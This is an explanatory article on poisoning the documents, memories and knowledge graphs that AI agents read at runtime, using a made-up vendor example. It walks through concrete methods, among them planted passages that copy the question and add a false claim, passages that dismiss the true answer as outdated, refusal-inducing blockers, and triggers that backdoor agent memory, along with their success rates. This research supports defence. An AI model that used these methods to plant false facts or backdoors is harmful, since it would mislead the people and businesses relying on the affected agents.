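# Poisoning the documents, memories and knowledge graphs that AI agents consult at runtime

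## What agents look up at runtime and what it means to poison it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results before it decides what to do next. Much of what it reads is stored outside the model, such as company documents, notes the agent saved in earlier sessions, and databases of facts. A runtime store is any collection that an agent reads while working. Someone who can write to such a store can change what the agent concludes without changing the model. Runtime poisoning means planting or altering entries for that purpose.

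Recent research covers attacks on the store much more than defenses of it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 papers by the point at which each attack or defense acts. Of the 64 attack papers, 42 plant content in the store before the system retrieves anything. Only 4 of the 56 defense papers work on the store itself. The others act during or after retrieval, or control who may see what.

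Suppose a company's payments agent gets the question "Is Quillon Freight approved for payment?" Quillon, a vendor invented for this example, failed its review, so the correct answer is no. An attacker, perhaps someone at Quillon, wants the agent to answer yes. The company might store Quillon's approval status as a sentence in a document, a note in the agent's memory or two linked entries in a knowledge graph, and the attack would be quite different in each case.

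### Documents

Systems that answer from documents mostly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches stored passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. In advance, a program splits each document into passages, and an encoder converts each passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder is usually a neural network much smaller than the language model, and developers train it so that texts about similar things get similar embeddings.

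When a question arrives, an encoder converts it in the same way, and the retriever (the component that does the searching) compares it with the stored passages. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, whose set-up much later work has borrowed, write the score of passage Tᵢ for question Q as

S(Q, Tᵢ) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim is a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers agree, such as their dot product. The retriever passes the k highest-scoring passages, the top-k, to the language model, which composes its answer from them. In the default set-up of Zou and colleagues, k was 5 and the collection held 2,681,468 passages. The retriever chooses these five by score alone, and the score measures relevance, regardless of whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

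In Quillon's case, the store holds a passage such as "Quillon Freight failed its vendor review and is not approved for payment." The attacker adds another passage on the same subject with the opposite conclusion. The added passage has no effect unless it ranks in the top-k for the question. Even then, the genuine passage may also be retrieved, and the model has to choose between them.

### Memories

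Agent memory consists of entries that an agent saves from past work and retrieves in later sessions. Ordinary chat assistants also keep memories, including personal preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions (Microsoft, 2026). For poisoning, the most important difference between memory and a document collection is that the agent writes the memory itself.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system as a store, a write function that turns the agent's current context into an update, and a retrieval function that maps a query to stored entries. The paper identifies four ways that entries get into the store. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to save something. It may apply a standing policy from its system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions), often one as vague as saving whatever is important. It may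 summarize a session when the conversation grows too long for the model to handle at once. Or it may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases, the model's own judgment plays a large part in what is stored.

Systems also differ in how they read memory. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. HERMES copies a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry in that snapshot is in the prompt without having to rank highly in a search.

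Entries also change between being written and being read, because the system indexes, compresses and merges them. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that when a system distills a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson may get higher priority at retrieval and seem more authoritative than the original entry.

Suppose the agent's memory contains the entry "Finance rejected Quillon Freight; do not pay." The attacker cannot open the memory, but can send an invoice with a cover letter that mentions in passing that Quillon has since cleared its review. If the agent saves this as a useful fact about the vendor, a later session may start from a note that looks like the agent's own knowledge. The software-security foundation OWASP treats this as the core of the problem in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026),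 which warns of an agent that takes in untrusted input and then "carries it forward".

### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities (nodes) joined by named relations (edges). Each fact is a triple made up of a first entity, a relation and a second entity. Quillon's status requires two triples, (Quillon Freight, assessed in, Review 118) and (Review 118, outcome, rejected). The payment question is therefore a multi-hop question, which means that answering it requires joining two or more facts. The agent has to get from the vendor to the review, and from the review to its outcome.

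Human curators build some graphs, and language models build others by extracting triples from a document collection. When a system retrieves from a graph extracted this way to answer questions, the approach is called GraphRAG. During extraction, the system also merges entities that appear to be the same and converts differently worded relations to a common form, so a mistake about Quillon in one document can end up attached to the same node as the correct fact from another. Lin and colleagues describe an attack on graph-based agent memory that exploits this step by introducing conflicting relations through ordinary conversation.

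An attacker can therefore poison a knowledge graph in two ways, and *Making Theft Useless* (2026), a paper about protecting proprietary graphs, covers both. The attacker can inject triples that form misleading paths or make a node look more important to the retriever than it is, or make small changes to the source text before the graph is built from it.

The effect of either depends on how the agent reads the graph. Under similarity search, the system embeds nodes or triples and ranks them against the question, as it does with passages, so a false triple matters only if it ranks high. Under traversal, the agent starts at a node and follows edges outward. With a structured query, it asks in a formal language for the outcome of the review in which Quillon was assessed, and gets back exactly what matches. If the attacker has changed the last edge to point to "approved" instead of "rejected",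 the query returns only "approved". An attacker who can only add edges leaves Review 118 with two outcomes, which is a much weaker position. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) studies direct editing of a graph of 42 million nodes that agents query with no retrieval or embedding layer in between. The attack relies on the agents' trust in query results.

### Who can write, what they know and how much they may plant

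A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can do. Results in this field vary a lot with the threat model, so it deserves more attention than the headline percentages.

Zou and colleagues list several people who could write to a document store: vandals who edit Wikipedia pages it draws on, people who post fake news or run malicious websites, and company insiders. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. For memory, Dash and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who cannot read or modify the store or pose as the user and can only place text in web pages, emails, files or tool outputs that the agent will process anyway. Editing a knowledge graph directly requires write access to its database, which an outsider is unlikely to have but a careless or bribed employee might.

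Most attack papers assume the attacker has write access. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes an attacker who can add documents but cannot delete or alter existing ones. It leaves open whether any particular deployment would allow even adding documents.

Researchers usually classify attackers by what they know, as white-box if they have the parameters of some component and black-box if they don't. Zou and colleagues apply this distinction to the retriever. Their white-box attacker has its parameters, which is realistic where a product uses a publicly available retriever, while their black-box attacker can neither inspect nor query it. Neither attacker has access to the language model or to the texts already in the database. The meaning of "black-box" varies, however. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), the black-box attacker knows the type of retriever, the preprocessing steps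 and the family of language model.

Many attacks in the literature also assume that the attacker knows the question in advance. That assumption is easy to meet for Quillon, since anyone can guess what a payments agent will look up, but in other settings knowing the question gives the attacker a real advantage. Xu and colleagues count 31 of 64 attack papers that do without a fixed list of targets, for instance by trying to steer every future answer about some topic, but only 2 of 56 defense papers built for that case.

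The budget is the number of passages, memory entries, edges or nodes the attacker may add or change. Zou and colleagues allow five passages per question, and Lu and colleagues allow one. *Cordon-MAS* allows one to five where the system retrieves ten. A budget is better compared with k, the number of passages retrieved, than with the size of the whole store. When k is 5, five planted passages can make up all the retrieved text, even in a collection of 2,681,468. In Zou and colleagues' black-box test on that collection, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes the related objection that such attacks work only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the retrieved texts.

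Attacks also differ in their aim. An attacker may want a specific wrong answer, such as a yes for Quillon, or general damage, such as an agent that can no longer answer questions about any vendor. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes the first as an integrity violation and the second as an availability breakdown.

### What counts as a successful attack

Attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the attacker gets the intended result. For an attacker who wants chosen answers, Zou and colleagues define it over M questions Q₁ … Q_M, each with a target answer Rᵢ:

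attack success rate = (number of questions Qᵢ for which the system, reading the poisoned store, answers Rᵢ) ÷ M

To decide whether the system "answers Rᵢ", Zou and colleagues check whether the target answer appears anywhere in the output. This works fairly well for names. When they checked by hand, the black-box success rate against GPT-4 on one dataset fell from 97% to 92%, and the rate against PaLM 2 rose from 97% to 98%. The test would be useless for Quillon, because "approved" also appears in "not approved". Lu and colleagues have a language model judge the meaning instead.

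Under this definition, a refusal counts as a failed attack. If the agent replies that it cannot determine Quillon's status, it has not given the target answer. This fits the attacker's purpose, since a refusal doesn't get Quillon paid, but it can make a defense look better than it is. A system that declined every question would have an attack success rate of zero and be useless, so that rate should be reported with the system's accuracy and its refusal rate (the share of questions a defended system declines to answer). The definition also doesn't fit an attacker who wants to cause general damage, because a refusal achieves that aim.

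Success rates in memory papers can also mislead because an attack on memory has to succeed twice, first at writing an entry and again when the agent uses it. Dash and colleagues reserve "attack success rate" for the writing. One of their attacks, which plants an instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common affirmative reply, got its entry into OpenClaw's memory in 67.89% of cases. Of the entries that got in, 13.79% influenced a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 9%, so a reader who saw only the first figure would overestimate the danger. Lin and colleagues report a similar gap for another attack, InjecMEM, which succeeded in 76.6% of cases where the system retrieved the poisoned entry but only 35.6% overall.

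### Training-time poisoning and prompt injection

Training-time poisoning means planting data in a training set so that the trained model itself behaves wrongly. NIST separates it from attacks at runtime by the attacker's capability. Training data control is the power to insert or modify training samples, and resource control is the power to modify documents or web pages that a model will take in while running. The practical difference lies in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that fix the model's behavior. Runtime poisoning leaves them alone. If the company finds the false passage about Quillon and deletes it, the next retrieval is clean. Had the falsehood entered through training, there would be no entry to delete. (Memory sits somewhere in between, since summaries and other copies derived from a bad entry can outlive it.)

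Attackers may also have easier access to the documents an agent looks up than to its model's training. Zou and colleagues note that poisoning a language model's training is hard when the model comes from a large company such as Meta or Google. A victim using such a model may well index web pages that anyone can edit.

Some cases fall between poisoning a model and poisoning what it looks up at runtime. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, went wrong within 24 hours because it kept updating on what users wrote to it. The hostile messages arrived while the system was running, but they changed the model, and NIST counts the incident as a poisoning attack on a learning system. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that tamper with the retriever's fine-tuning so that it favors an attacker's passages, which poisons both the retriever and the store it searches. A single false web page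 can also end up in one company's training set and another's document index.

Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from runtime poisoning. It plants instructions in text that a model will read, which works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. An invoice containing an instruction to release the payment is a prompt injection, while a passage reporting that Quillon passed its review is poisoning with a false fact, which leads the agent to the wrong conclusion through its normal reasoning. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) draws roughly this distinction, between malicious data that manipulates the output and external data that merely carries a payload aimed at the model.

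Official catalogues classify this kind of poisoning differently. NIST files the *PoisonedRAG* attack under indirect prompt injection, although Zou and colleagues say the absence of instructions sets their method apart. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* entry in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers both false information and injected instructions. OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, as reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, has separate entries for prompt injection, for data and model poisoning, and for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. *Oracle Poisoning* argues that ATLAS does not yet distinguish poisoned runtime stores from poisoned training data. That seems too strong, because ATLAS has the RAG entry and another, MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, that covers memory, but the criticism is more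 convincing for graphs that agents query.

In agent memory, the two kinds of attack regularly occur together, with an injection delivering a poisoned entry that stays in memory. Microsoft found that companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers identified 50 such prompts from 31 companies. These were attempts, and their success varied by assistant and over time. In Microsoft's example scenario, which is close to the Quillon case, a finance chief clicks a button on a blog post, asks an assistant weeks later to compare cloud vendors, and gets a strong recommendation for one of them.

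The prompt behind that button contained a command, so a filter that searches incoming text for commands might catch it. The same filter would find no command in the sentence "Quillon Freight passed its review in March."

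## Poisoned passages in document collections

A planted sentence such as "Quillon Freight passed its review in March" changes the payments agent's answer only if the retriever selects it and the model bases its answer on it. Zou and colleagues treated these requirements as two conditions that an attacker can work on separately. Most later attacks are attempts to meet one of them with less effort or more reliably.

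### The two conditions

Let D be the collection, Γ the set of planted passages, Q the question and R the answer the attacker wants. Write Top_k(Q; D ∪ Γ) for the k passages that the retriever returns from the poisoned collection. A planted passage P should then satisfy:

retrieval condition: P ∈ Top_k(Q; D ∪ Γ)

generation condition: LLM(Q, {P}) = R

The generation condition requires the model to answer R when P is the only passage in its context. This approximates the attacker's actual goal, LLM(Q, Top_k(Q; D ∪ Γ)) = R, where the model answers R given all the retrieved passages. The attacker usually can't see the other passages and so can't test this goal directly, but can test a single passage on any language model. A passage that produces R on its own may fail to do so when a genuine passage is retrieved with it. Much of the variation in published success rates comes from this difference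 between the condition and the goal.

Suppose the payments agent reads five passages, and the best genuine matches for "Is Quillon Freight approved for payment?" score 0.81, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.61. The first records the failed review, and the rest are old invoices and contract terms. A planted passage that scores 0.78 ranks second and pushes out the one that scored 0.61, so it meets the retrieval condition. The agent now reads both the failed review and the false approval and must choose between them. If the attacker instead plants five passages that all score above 0.81, the failed review drops out and the agent sees only approvals.

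The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer, while a persuasive paragraph may be worded too differently from the question to rank well. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts joined end to end, P = S ⊕ I, where S gets the passage retrieved and I contains the false claim.

### From corpus poisoning to PoisonedRAG

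Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, had already attacked retrieval alone, targeting dense retrievers, which compare embeddings rather than matching words. They took an ordinary passage and replaced one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the retriever's gradients to find replacements that brought the passage closer to a set of training questions. They then counted how often the altered passage appeared in the top 20 results for questions they had not used.

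Contriever, a retriever trained without labeled pairs of questions and passages, returned a single planted passage for 84.2% of test questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions answered from Wikipedia. With ten planted passages, it returned at least one for 98.1% of the questions. Retrievers trained on labeled pairs were less vulnerable. With 50 planted passages, one of them returned at least one for 18.8% of the questions, but with 500, every dense retriever in that test did so for at least half.

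Unlike most later attacks, this one does not require knowing the questions in advance. It does require the retriever's parameters, because passages optimized for one family of retrievers had no effect on another, or on BM25, a standard keyword-search method. The passages are also mostly gibberish, so they don't support any particular answer. When Zou and colleagues ran this attack on a complete RAG system, 99% of the retrieved passages were planted, but the system gave the target answer only 1% of the time.

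PoisonedRAG adds the missing half. To produce I, it asks GPT-4 for a text of about 30 words that supports the target answer, checks whether a model reading only that text gives the answer, and tries again if not. Between one and three attempts were enough on average. In the black-box variant, S is simply a copy of the question. In the white-box variant, the attacker starts from the question and swaps tokens to solve

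S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

so that the whole passage lands as close to the question as possible.

Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each of 100 questions from three datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (multi-hop questions, 5,233,329 passages) and MS-MARCO (web search questions, 8,841,823 passages). With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions, in that order, and the white-box attack on 97%, 94% and 90%. Access to the retriever helped the attacker very little, because including a copy of the question in a passage was already enough to get it retrieved.

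Testing the two parts separately shows what each contributes. On Natural Questions, passages containing only the question filled the top five search results, but the attack succeeded just 3% of the time. With only the false claim, success was limited to 69% because the planted passages took about half of those places. On HotpotQA, the claim alone was enough for every question.

These success rates depend on conditions that favor the attacker. The attacker plants five passages and the model is given only five, so it has almost nothing else to read. The rates also depend on the model. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the black-box attack on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. The planted passages again took 96% of the places, but the attack succeeded on only 62% of questions. They attribute the drop mainly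 to the different model.

### One passage instead of five

An attacker who can plant only one passage usually has to make the model favor it over a genuine one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* limited PoisonedRAG to one passage, and its success rate fell to between 48% and 83% across three datasets and four GPT models. The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, reached 84% to 98% with one passage. It works by mentioning the correct answer, dismissing it as outdated and presenting the attacker's answer as current. For Quillon, that would be a note acknowledging the failed review and reporting that a later one had replaced it. If the model also retrieves the genuine record, that record is consistent with the note. The attacker has to know the correct answer, as someone at Quillon would.

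Poisoned passages often compete with few correct ones. In a check of 50 Natural Questions queries, the same paper found that for most queries, fewer than three of the top five passages contained the correct answer.

Later attacks add detail to this kind of story. Lu and colleagues invent events that explain why the answer changed and several authorities that endorse the new one. With a single passage, their attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, and it either matched the best rival attack or beat it by up to 11 percentage points. But they indexed only the genuine passages linked to their test questions, about 120 for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA, so their experiment is a weak test of the retrieval condition. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents the false answer as the conclusion of a chain of evidence with signs of authority, and reports that one document is enough even for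 multi-hop questions.

The success rates are lower under stricter scoring. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) compared five attacks, each planting one passage per question in a collection of 361,000, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. By this standard, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 48.2% of questions and Qian's own attack on 57.5%. PoisonedRAG's rate was 64.3% when the target answer only had to appear somewhere in the output. The GPT-4-judged rates may still be too high, because the judge counted 21.3% of answers as successes even when the planted passage contained no false claim. The tests used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023.

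Qian's attack produces more natural text than PoisonedRAG. Human reviewers flagged 14.7% of the passages from Qian's attack as suspicious, compared with 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's and 7.3% of genuine ones.

A model's existing knowledge also offers some protection. Qian attributes about 18% of the attack's failures to well-established facts, such as the speed of light, where the model answered from its own knowledge instead of the planted passage. The payments agent would lack this protection because no model learns in training whether one company approved Quillon.

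### Why a few passages are enough in a collection of millions

In the worked example, a planted passage has to beat the fifth-best genuine passage, which scores 0.61. In general, a single planted passage gets in if

S(Q, P) > s_k

where s_k is the k-th highest score among the genuine passages. Adding a million passages about cooking to the company's collection would leave s_k where it is. Adding ten more about Quillon's review would raise it. The planted passage is competing for five or ten places against the documents closest to the question, and the rest of the collection hardly matters.

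Retrieval measurements fit this account. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) studied a small rule base. When it contained one planted rule, 1.6% of the entries, about 85% of prompts retrieved that rule. The benefit of planting more rules tailed off at about 7.7% of entries, once planted rules had taken most of the places in the retrieved results.

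Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested only retrieval, using two scientific collections, SciFact (5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents). Each planted document contained the question followed by other text. With a retriever that merges keyword and semantic rankings, one such document reached the top ten for every SciFact question and for 88.9% of NFCorpus questions. Planting five documents instead of one (0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus) barely changed those figures but pushed out genuine evidence. On SciFact, the share of questions with at least one relevant genuine document in the top ten fell from 64.7% to 54.7%.

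Sung and colleagues also varied how much of the question the attacker knows. On 162 longer SciFact questions, planted documents containing two random words from the question, about a fifth of its usable words, reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. Four words raised this to 89.5%. An attacker who can guess what people will ask about, but not the exact wording, therefore has a good chance of getting a planted document retrieved.

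These collections are small, and Sung and colleagues generated no answers, so they tested only the retrieval condition. Studies that enlarged the collection and measured the answers test the argument more rigorously. The table shows results on Natural Questions. Scoring differs between studies, so results are comparable only within a row.

| Study and attack | Change to the collection | Attack success rate |
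|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, PoisonedRAG | From 2.7 million to 21 million passages | 97% → 95% |
| Qian, SilentRetrieval | From 100,000 to 21 million passages | 59.8% → 41.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG | More correct-answer texts, in two steps | 62% → 11% → 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, a CorruptRAG variant | More correct-answer texts, in two steps | 88% → 50% → 20% |

Collection size alone had little effect on the attack by Zou and colleagues, which had five passages for each question to fill five places, but it had more effect on Qian's, which had only one. Over the same 210-fold growth, the share of Qian's planted passages in the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, presumably because a bigger slice of Wikipedia contains more good matches for any given question. The attack's success rate fell further. Qian suggests that genuine passages diluted the false claim even when the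 model saw it, but the model read only the top five, so some of the planted passages counted as retrieved never reached it. The attack still kept about two-thirds of its success when planted passages fell from 3.45% of the collection to 0.016%.

The large falls came when Zhang and colleagues added texts with the correct answer, which compete with the planted passages for the same places and give the model something true to read. The number of planted passages should therefore be compared with the number of good genuine passages on the question. A fact that appears in dozens of documents is hard to displace with one or two planted ones. Quillon's failed review is very exposed because it is recorded only once.

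CorruptRAG held up better because its passages are written to discredit the genuine ones. On MS-MARCO, a variant still succeeded on 44% of questions after the larger expansion. Retrieving more passages also does little to stop it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found similar success rates when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of five. Zhang and colleagues explain that the original collections contain few correct passages for most questions, so the additional ones retrieved are mostly irrelevant.

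The subject of the collection may also matter. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 11.1% on a collection of technical security posts, but this was one success in a pilot of nine trials.

### Blocking an answer

Some attackers only need to stop the system from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this jamming. The attacker plants a single "blocker" document that makes the system decline a question it would otherwise have answered, supposedly because it lacks information or because answering would be unsafe. A business might want to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries, or an employee might want to hide customer complaints. Users are used to seeing refusals and can't check them against the facts as they could a wrong answer.

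A blocker has the same two parts, and the first is a copy of the question, used for retrieval. This copy alone got over 97% of blockers into the top five retrieved documents, in collections of 2.6 million and 8.8 million documents. For the second part, Shafran and colleagues tried a direct instruction, a text written by another language model, and an optimization method that needs no access to the system's internals. The optimization starts from 50 meaningless tokens. In each round, it changes one token in 32 ways, queries the system with each version, and keeps the version whose response comes closest to a refusal.

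Across six open models, the optimized blockers prevented answers to between 28% and 73% of questions. The direct instruction did better in some settings, up to 90%, but it is a prompt injection and fails if the model ignores instructions in retrieved text. The optimized blockers contain no instruction, but making each one takes an average of 160 rounds and about 5,000 queries, and the attacker has to keep editing a document that the system keeps re-indexing. They also transferred poorly, with a blocker made for one model preventing answers to at most 19% of questions on another.

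Models with higher scores on a standard safety benchmark were more vulnerable to jamming, probably because models earn those scores partly by being willing to refuse. Jamming also seems to depend more on a shortage of correct passages than planting false claims does. In the smaller of Zhang and colleagues' two expansions of Natural Questions, the success rates of three jamming attacks fell from 59–87% to 1–5%.

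### Agents that search repeatedly

In all of these tests, the system retrieves once, using the user's own question. An agent often searches several times and writes its own queries, which makes the retrieval condition harder to meet. Zou and colleagues tried PoisonedRAG on an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching until it is ready to answer. The black-box attack succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions from the three datasets, compared with over 90% on the basic system. They don't explain the drop. A likely reason is that passages carrying a copy of the user's question match the agent's own queries less well, which is how Zhang and colleagues account for a similar fall in multi-turn conversations. (PoisonedRAG is also weaker against GraphRAG systems.)

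However, more searching does not necessarily correct a bad start. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the attacker tampered with the retriever so that it promoted one chosen document. For at least 99.8% of the questions, that document appeared in every round of the agent's search. The agent searched for about one round longer than usual and still gave worse answers. This attacker is much stronger than one who can only plant passages, since a planted passage has to match each new query without help from the retriever.

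On the open web, a search returns a ranked list of titles and addresses, and the agent then chooses which pages to open. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) therefore keeps the number of planted pages fixed, varies how sophisticated they look, and records which ones the agent sees. This record distinguishes an agent that resisted a false page from one that never opened it.

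An attacker can avoid much of the work of getting a page to rank by adding text to one that already ranks well. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested this on agents that run many searches and write a report. The attacker picks pages that these agents often retrieve and anyone can post on, such as Reddit threads, and adds about 13 words to the snippet shown in the search results. The attacker doesn't need to know the model, its prompts or the user's exact question.

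A single altered page appeared in the search results of an agent called Co-STORM for 60.6% of queries. The agent added the page's false content to its working notes every time the page appeared, and the content reached 30.7% of the final reports. According to the paper, the main obstacle was therefore getting the page into the search results, though about half of the false content that reached the notes never reached the report. A related system, STORM, which interviews several simulated experts before writing, picked up the false content less consistently.

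The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Li and colleagues planted forum posts that led commercial agents to malicious websites. The posts affected the agents' actions, not just their answers.

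## Poisoned entries in agent memory

A planted forum post normally affects an agent only while the agent is reading it. If the agent saves something from the post to memory, it can still use that note in later sessions, even if the forum deletes the post.

The cover letter on the Quillon Freight invoice from earlier claims that the vendor has cleared its review. For that claim to get Quillon paid three weeks later, the agent has to read it, save it to memory, retrieve it when someone asks about the payment, and rely on it over any other evidence.

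### How the stages combine

The attack can fail at each of these points. The agent may save nothing from the letter, or save a summary that leaves out the review. Other notes about Quillon may outrank the false one in the later search, or the model may retrieve the false note and disregard it. Saving can also help the attacker. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Mao and colleagues in which agents' notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had.

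Once the agent has read the letter, the chance that the attack works is

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if saved and retrieved)

Suppose 100 such letters reach agents like this one. The agents save the claim from 80 letters, retrieve it later in 60 of those 80 cases, and approve the payment in 30 of those 60. The rates at the three stages are 80%, 75% and 50%, but the attacker gets paid only 30% of the time (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50).

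Multiplying the rates for each stage of an attack gives the overall success rate only if each rate covers just the cases that got through the previous stage, and papers differ on this. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put one malicious instruction into a single tool result and followed five memory systems through later tasks. A-MEM, one of the five, saved the instruction to memory in 98.9% of runs. The agent retrieved it on 89.8% of later tasks, and did what the attacker wanted on 23.4% of the tasks where it retrieved it. The retrieval rate covers all runs, including the few in which A-MEM saved nothing, so the overall rate is 0.898 × 0.234, or 21.0% of later tasks. Multiplying by 98.9% as well would count the saving stage twice.

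Multiplying the success rates of an attack's stages can also understate the attack. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average rates of 76.1% for writing, 94.2% for retrieval and 73.4% for use. The last figure is already measured over all attempts, so multiplying the three would wrongly give 53%.

These figures all apply to agents that have already read the attacker's text, but on the open web an agent may never find it. In the study of altered Reddit threads described earlier, the altered page was missing from the search results for about 40% of queries. An attack on memory would have failed for those queries because the agent would not have seen the text it was supposed to save.

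### Writing to the store directly

Attackers with the most access can add entries to the memory directly. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes such an attacker, who also has the encoder the agent uses to search its memory. The targeted agents store past requests with the actions taken, and imitate the examples they retrieve. Each poisoned entry adds a short trigger phrase to an ordinary request and pairs that request with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent. The entry should have no effect until a later request contains the trigger.

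The trigger's job is to make sure that such a request retrieves the poisoned entries. Chen and colleagues search for a phrase x that minimizes

L_uni(x) + λ L_cpt(x)

L_uni falls as requests containing x move away from the clusters that ordinary requests form in the embedding space. L_cpt falls as requests containing x move closer to one another, and λ sets the balance between the two. The trigger must also cause the harmful action and read naturally in context. A good trigger moves any request into a region of the embedding space that contains almost only poisoned entries, so they have little competition for the top-k places.

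Chen and colleagues tested three agents running on GPT-3.5 or Llama 3. One was for driving, one answered questions from Wikipedia passages and one handled hospital records. Each agent consulted a store of between 700 and 23,000 entries, including two to 20 planted by the attacker. In 81.2% of tests, everything the agent retrieved was poisoned, and the harmful outcome occurred in 62.6%. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point on average.

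The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate of over 80%, and Lin and colleagues repeat that number in their survey. But it matches the retrieval rate, while the rate of harmful outcomes was 62.6%. Even that may be too high. In one configuration of the question-answering agent, a rival attack filled the search results with poison in only 1.2% of tests, yet its measured rate of harmful outcomes was 45.1%. That agent answered only 51.0% of questions correctly without any attack, so the measure probably counts some mistakes that the poison didn't cause.

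### Planting memories through conversation

MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025, uses only ordinary questions to poison a memory that several users share. The attacker asks about the topic that a future victim will ask about, and adds reasoning steps that lead from the topic to the attacker's conclusion. The attacker shortens these additions over successive questions. The agent saves the reasoning as a record of its own past work, and may follow it when another user raises the same topic.

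Keeping each user's memories separate would block this, but some agents share memories across users. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Tag, a workplace agent that serves everyone in a Slack channel and builds up a shared context over time.

AgentPoison and MINJA both work only if the memory keeps the attacker's text more or less intact. Many current systems instead have a language model pick out facts and reword them before saving. Wang and colleagues compared a store that keeps text verbatim with three systems that reword it, using a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent. Each store began with 2,000 legitimate entries. The table gives the range of end-to-end success rates across the three agents.

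| Attack | Verbatim store | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison (adapted to conversation) | 43–72% | 6–31% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 11–26% | 1–3% | 3–14% |
| MemPoison | 92–99% | 89–90% | 77–83% | 91–95% |

AgentPoison failed because the extracting model dropped the trigger as noise, saved it separately from the false claim, or reworded it so that later requests no longer matched. Wang and colleagues also put it at a disadvantage by giving it no direct access to the memory store. MINJA has no such trigger, but it depends on a chain of reasoning, and the extracting model discarded parts of the chain or split it across separate entries.

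MemPoison, Wang and colleagues' own attack, gets around the rewording in two ways. Its trigger resembles the name of a place, person or organization, because models tend to copy names exactly when they summarize. A sentence then ties the trigger to the false claim so closely that the extracting model saves them as one fact. When they removed this link, the attack's success rate on Mem0 fell to zero. The reported rates cover only later requests that contain the trigger, so an attacker would still have to get it into a request, for instance by hiding it in a document the user asks the agent to summarize.

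Wang and colleagues then attacked Hermes Agent, an open-source agent in public use, through its normal chat interface. The success rate depended heavily on the model running the agent. The attack succeeded every time with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, 96% of the time with GPT-4o, 84% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71% with GPT-5.4 and only 12% with Claude Opus 4.6.

The attack had succeeded much more often against Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier test, at 88%. There, a separate memory system decided what to save, and Claude only used the saved entries to answer. In Hermes Agent, Claude also decides what to save, and it saved the poisoned entry in only 20% of attempts. Wang and colleagues attribute this low rate to safety training. If they are right, a model can reject a suspicious claim in a conversation and still rely on the same claim when it comes from memory.

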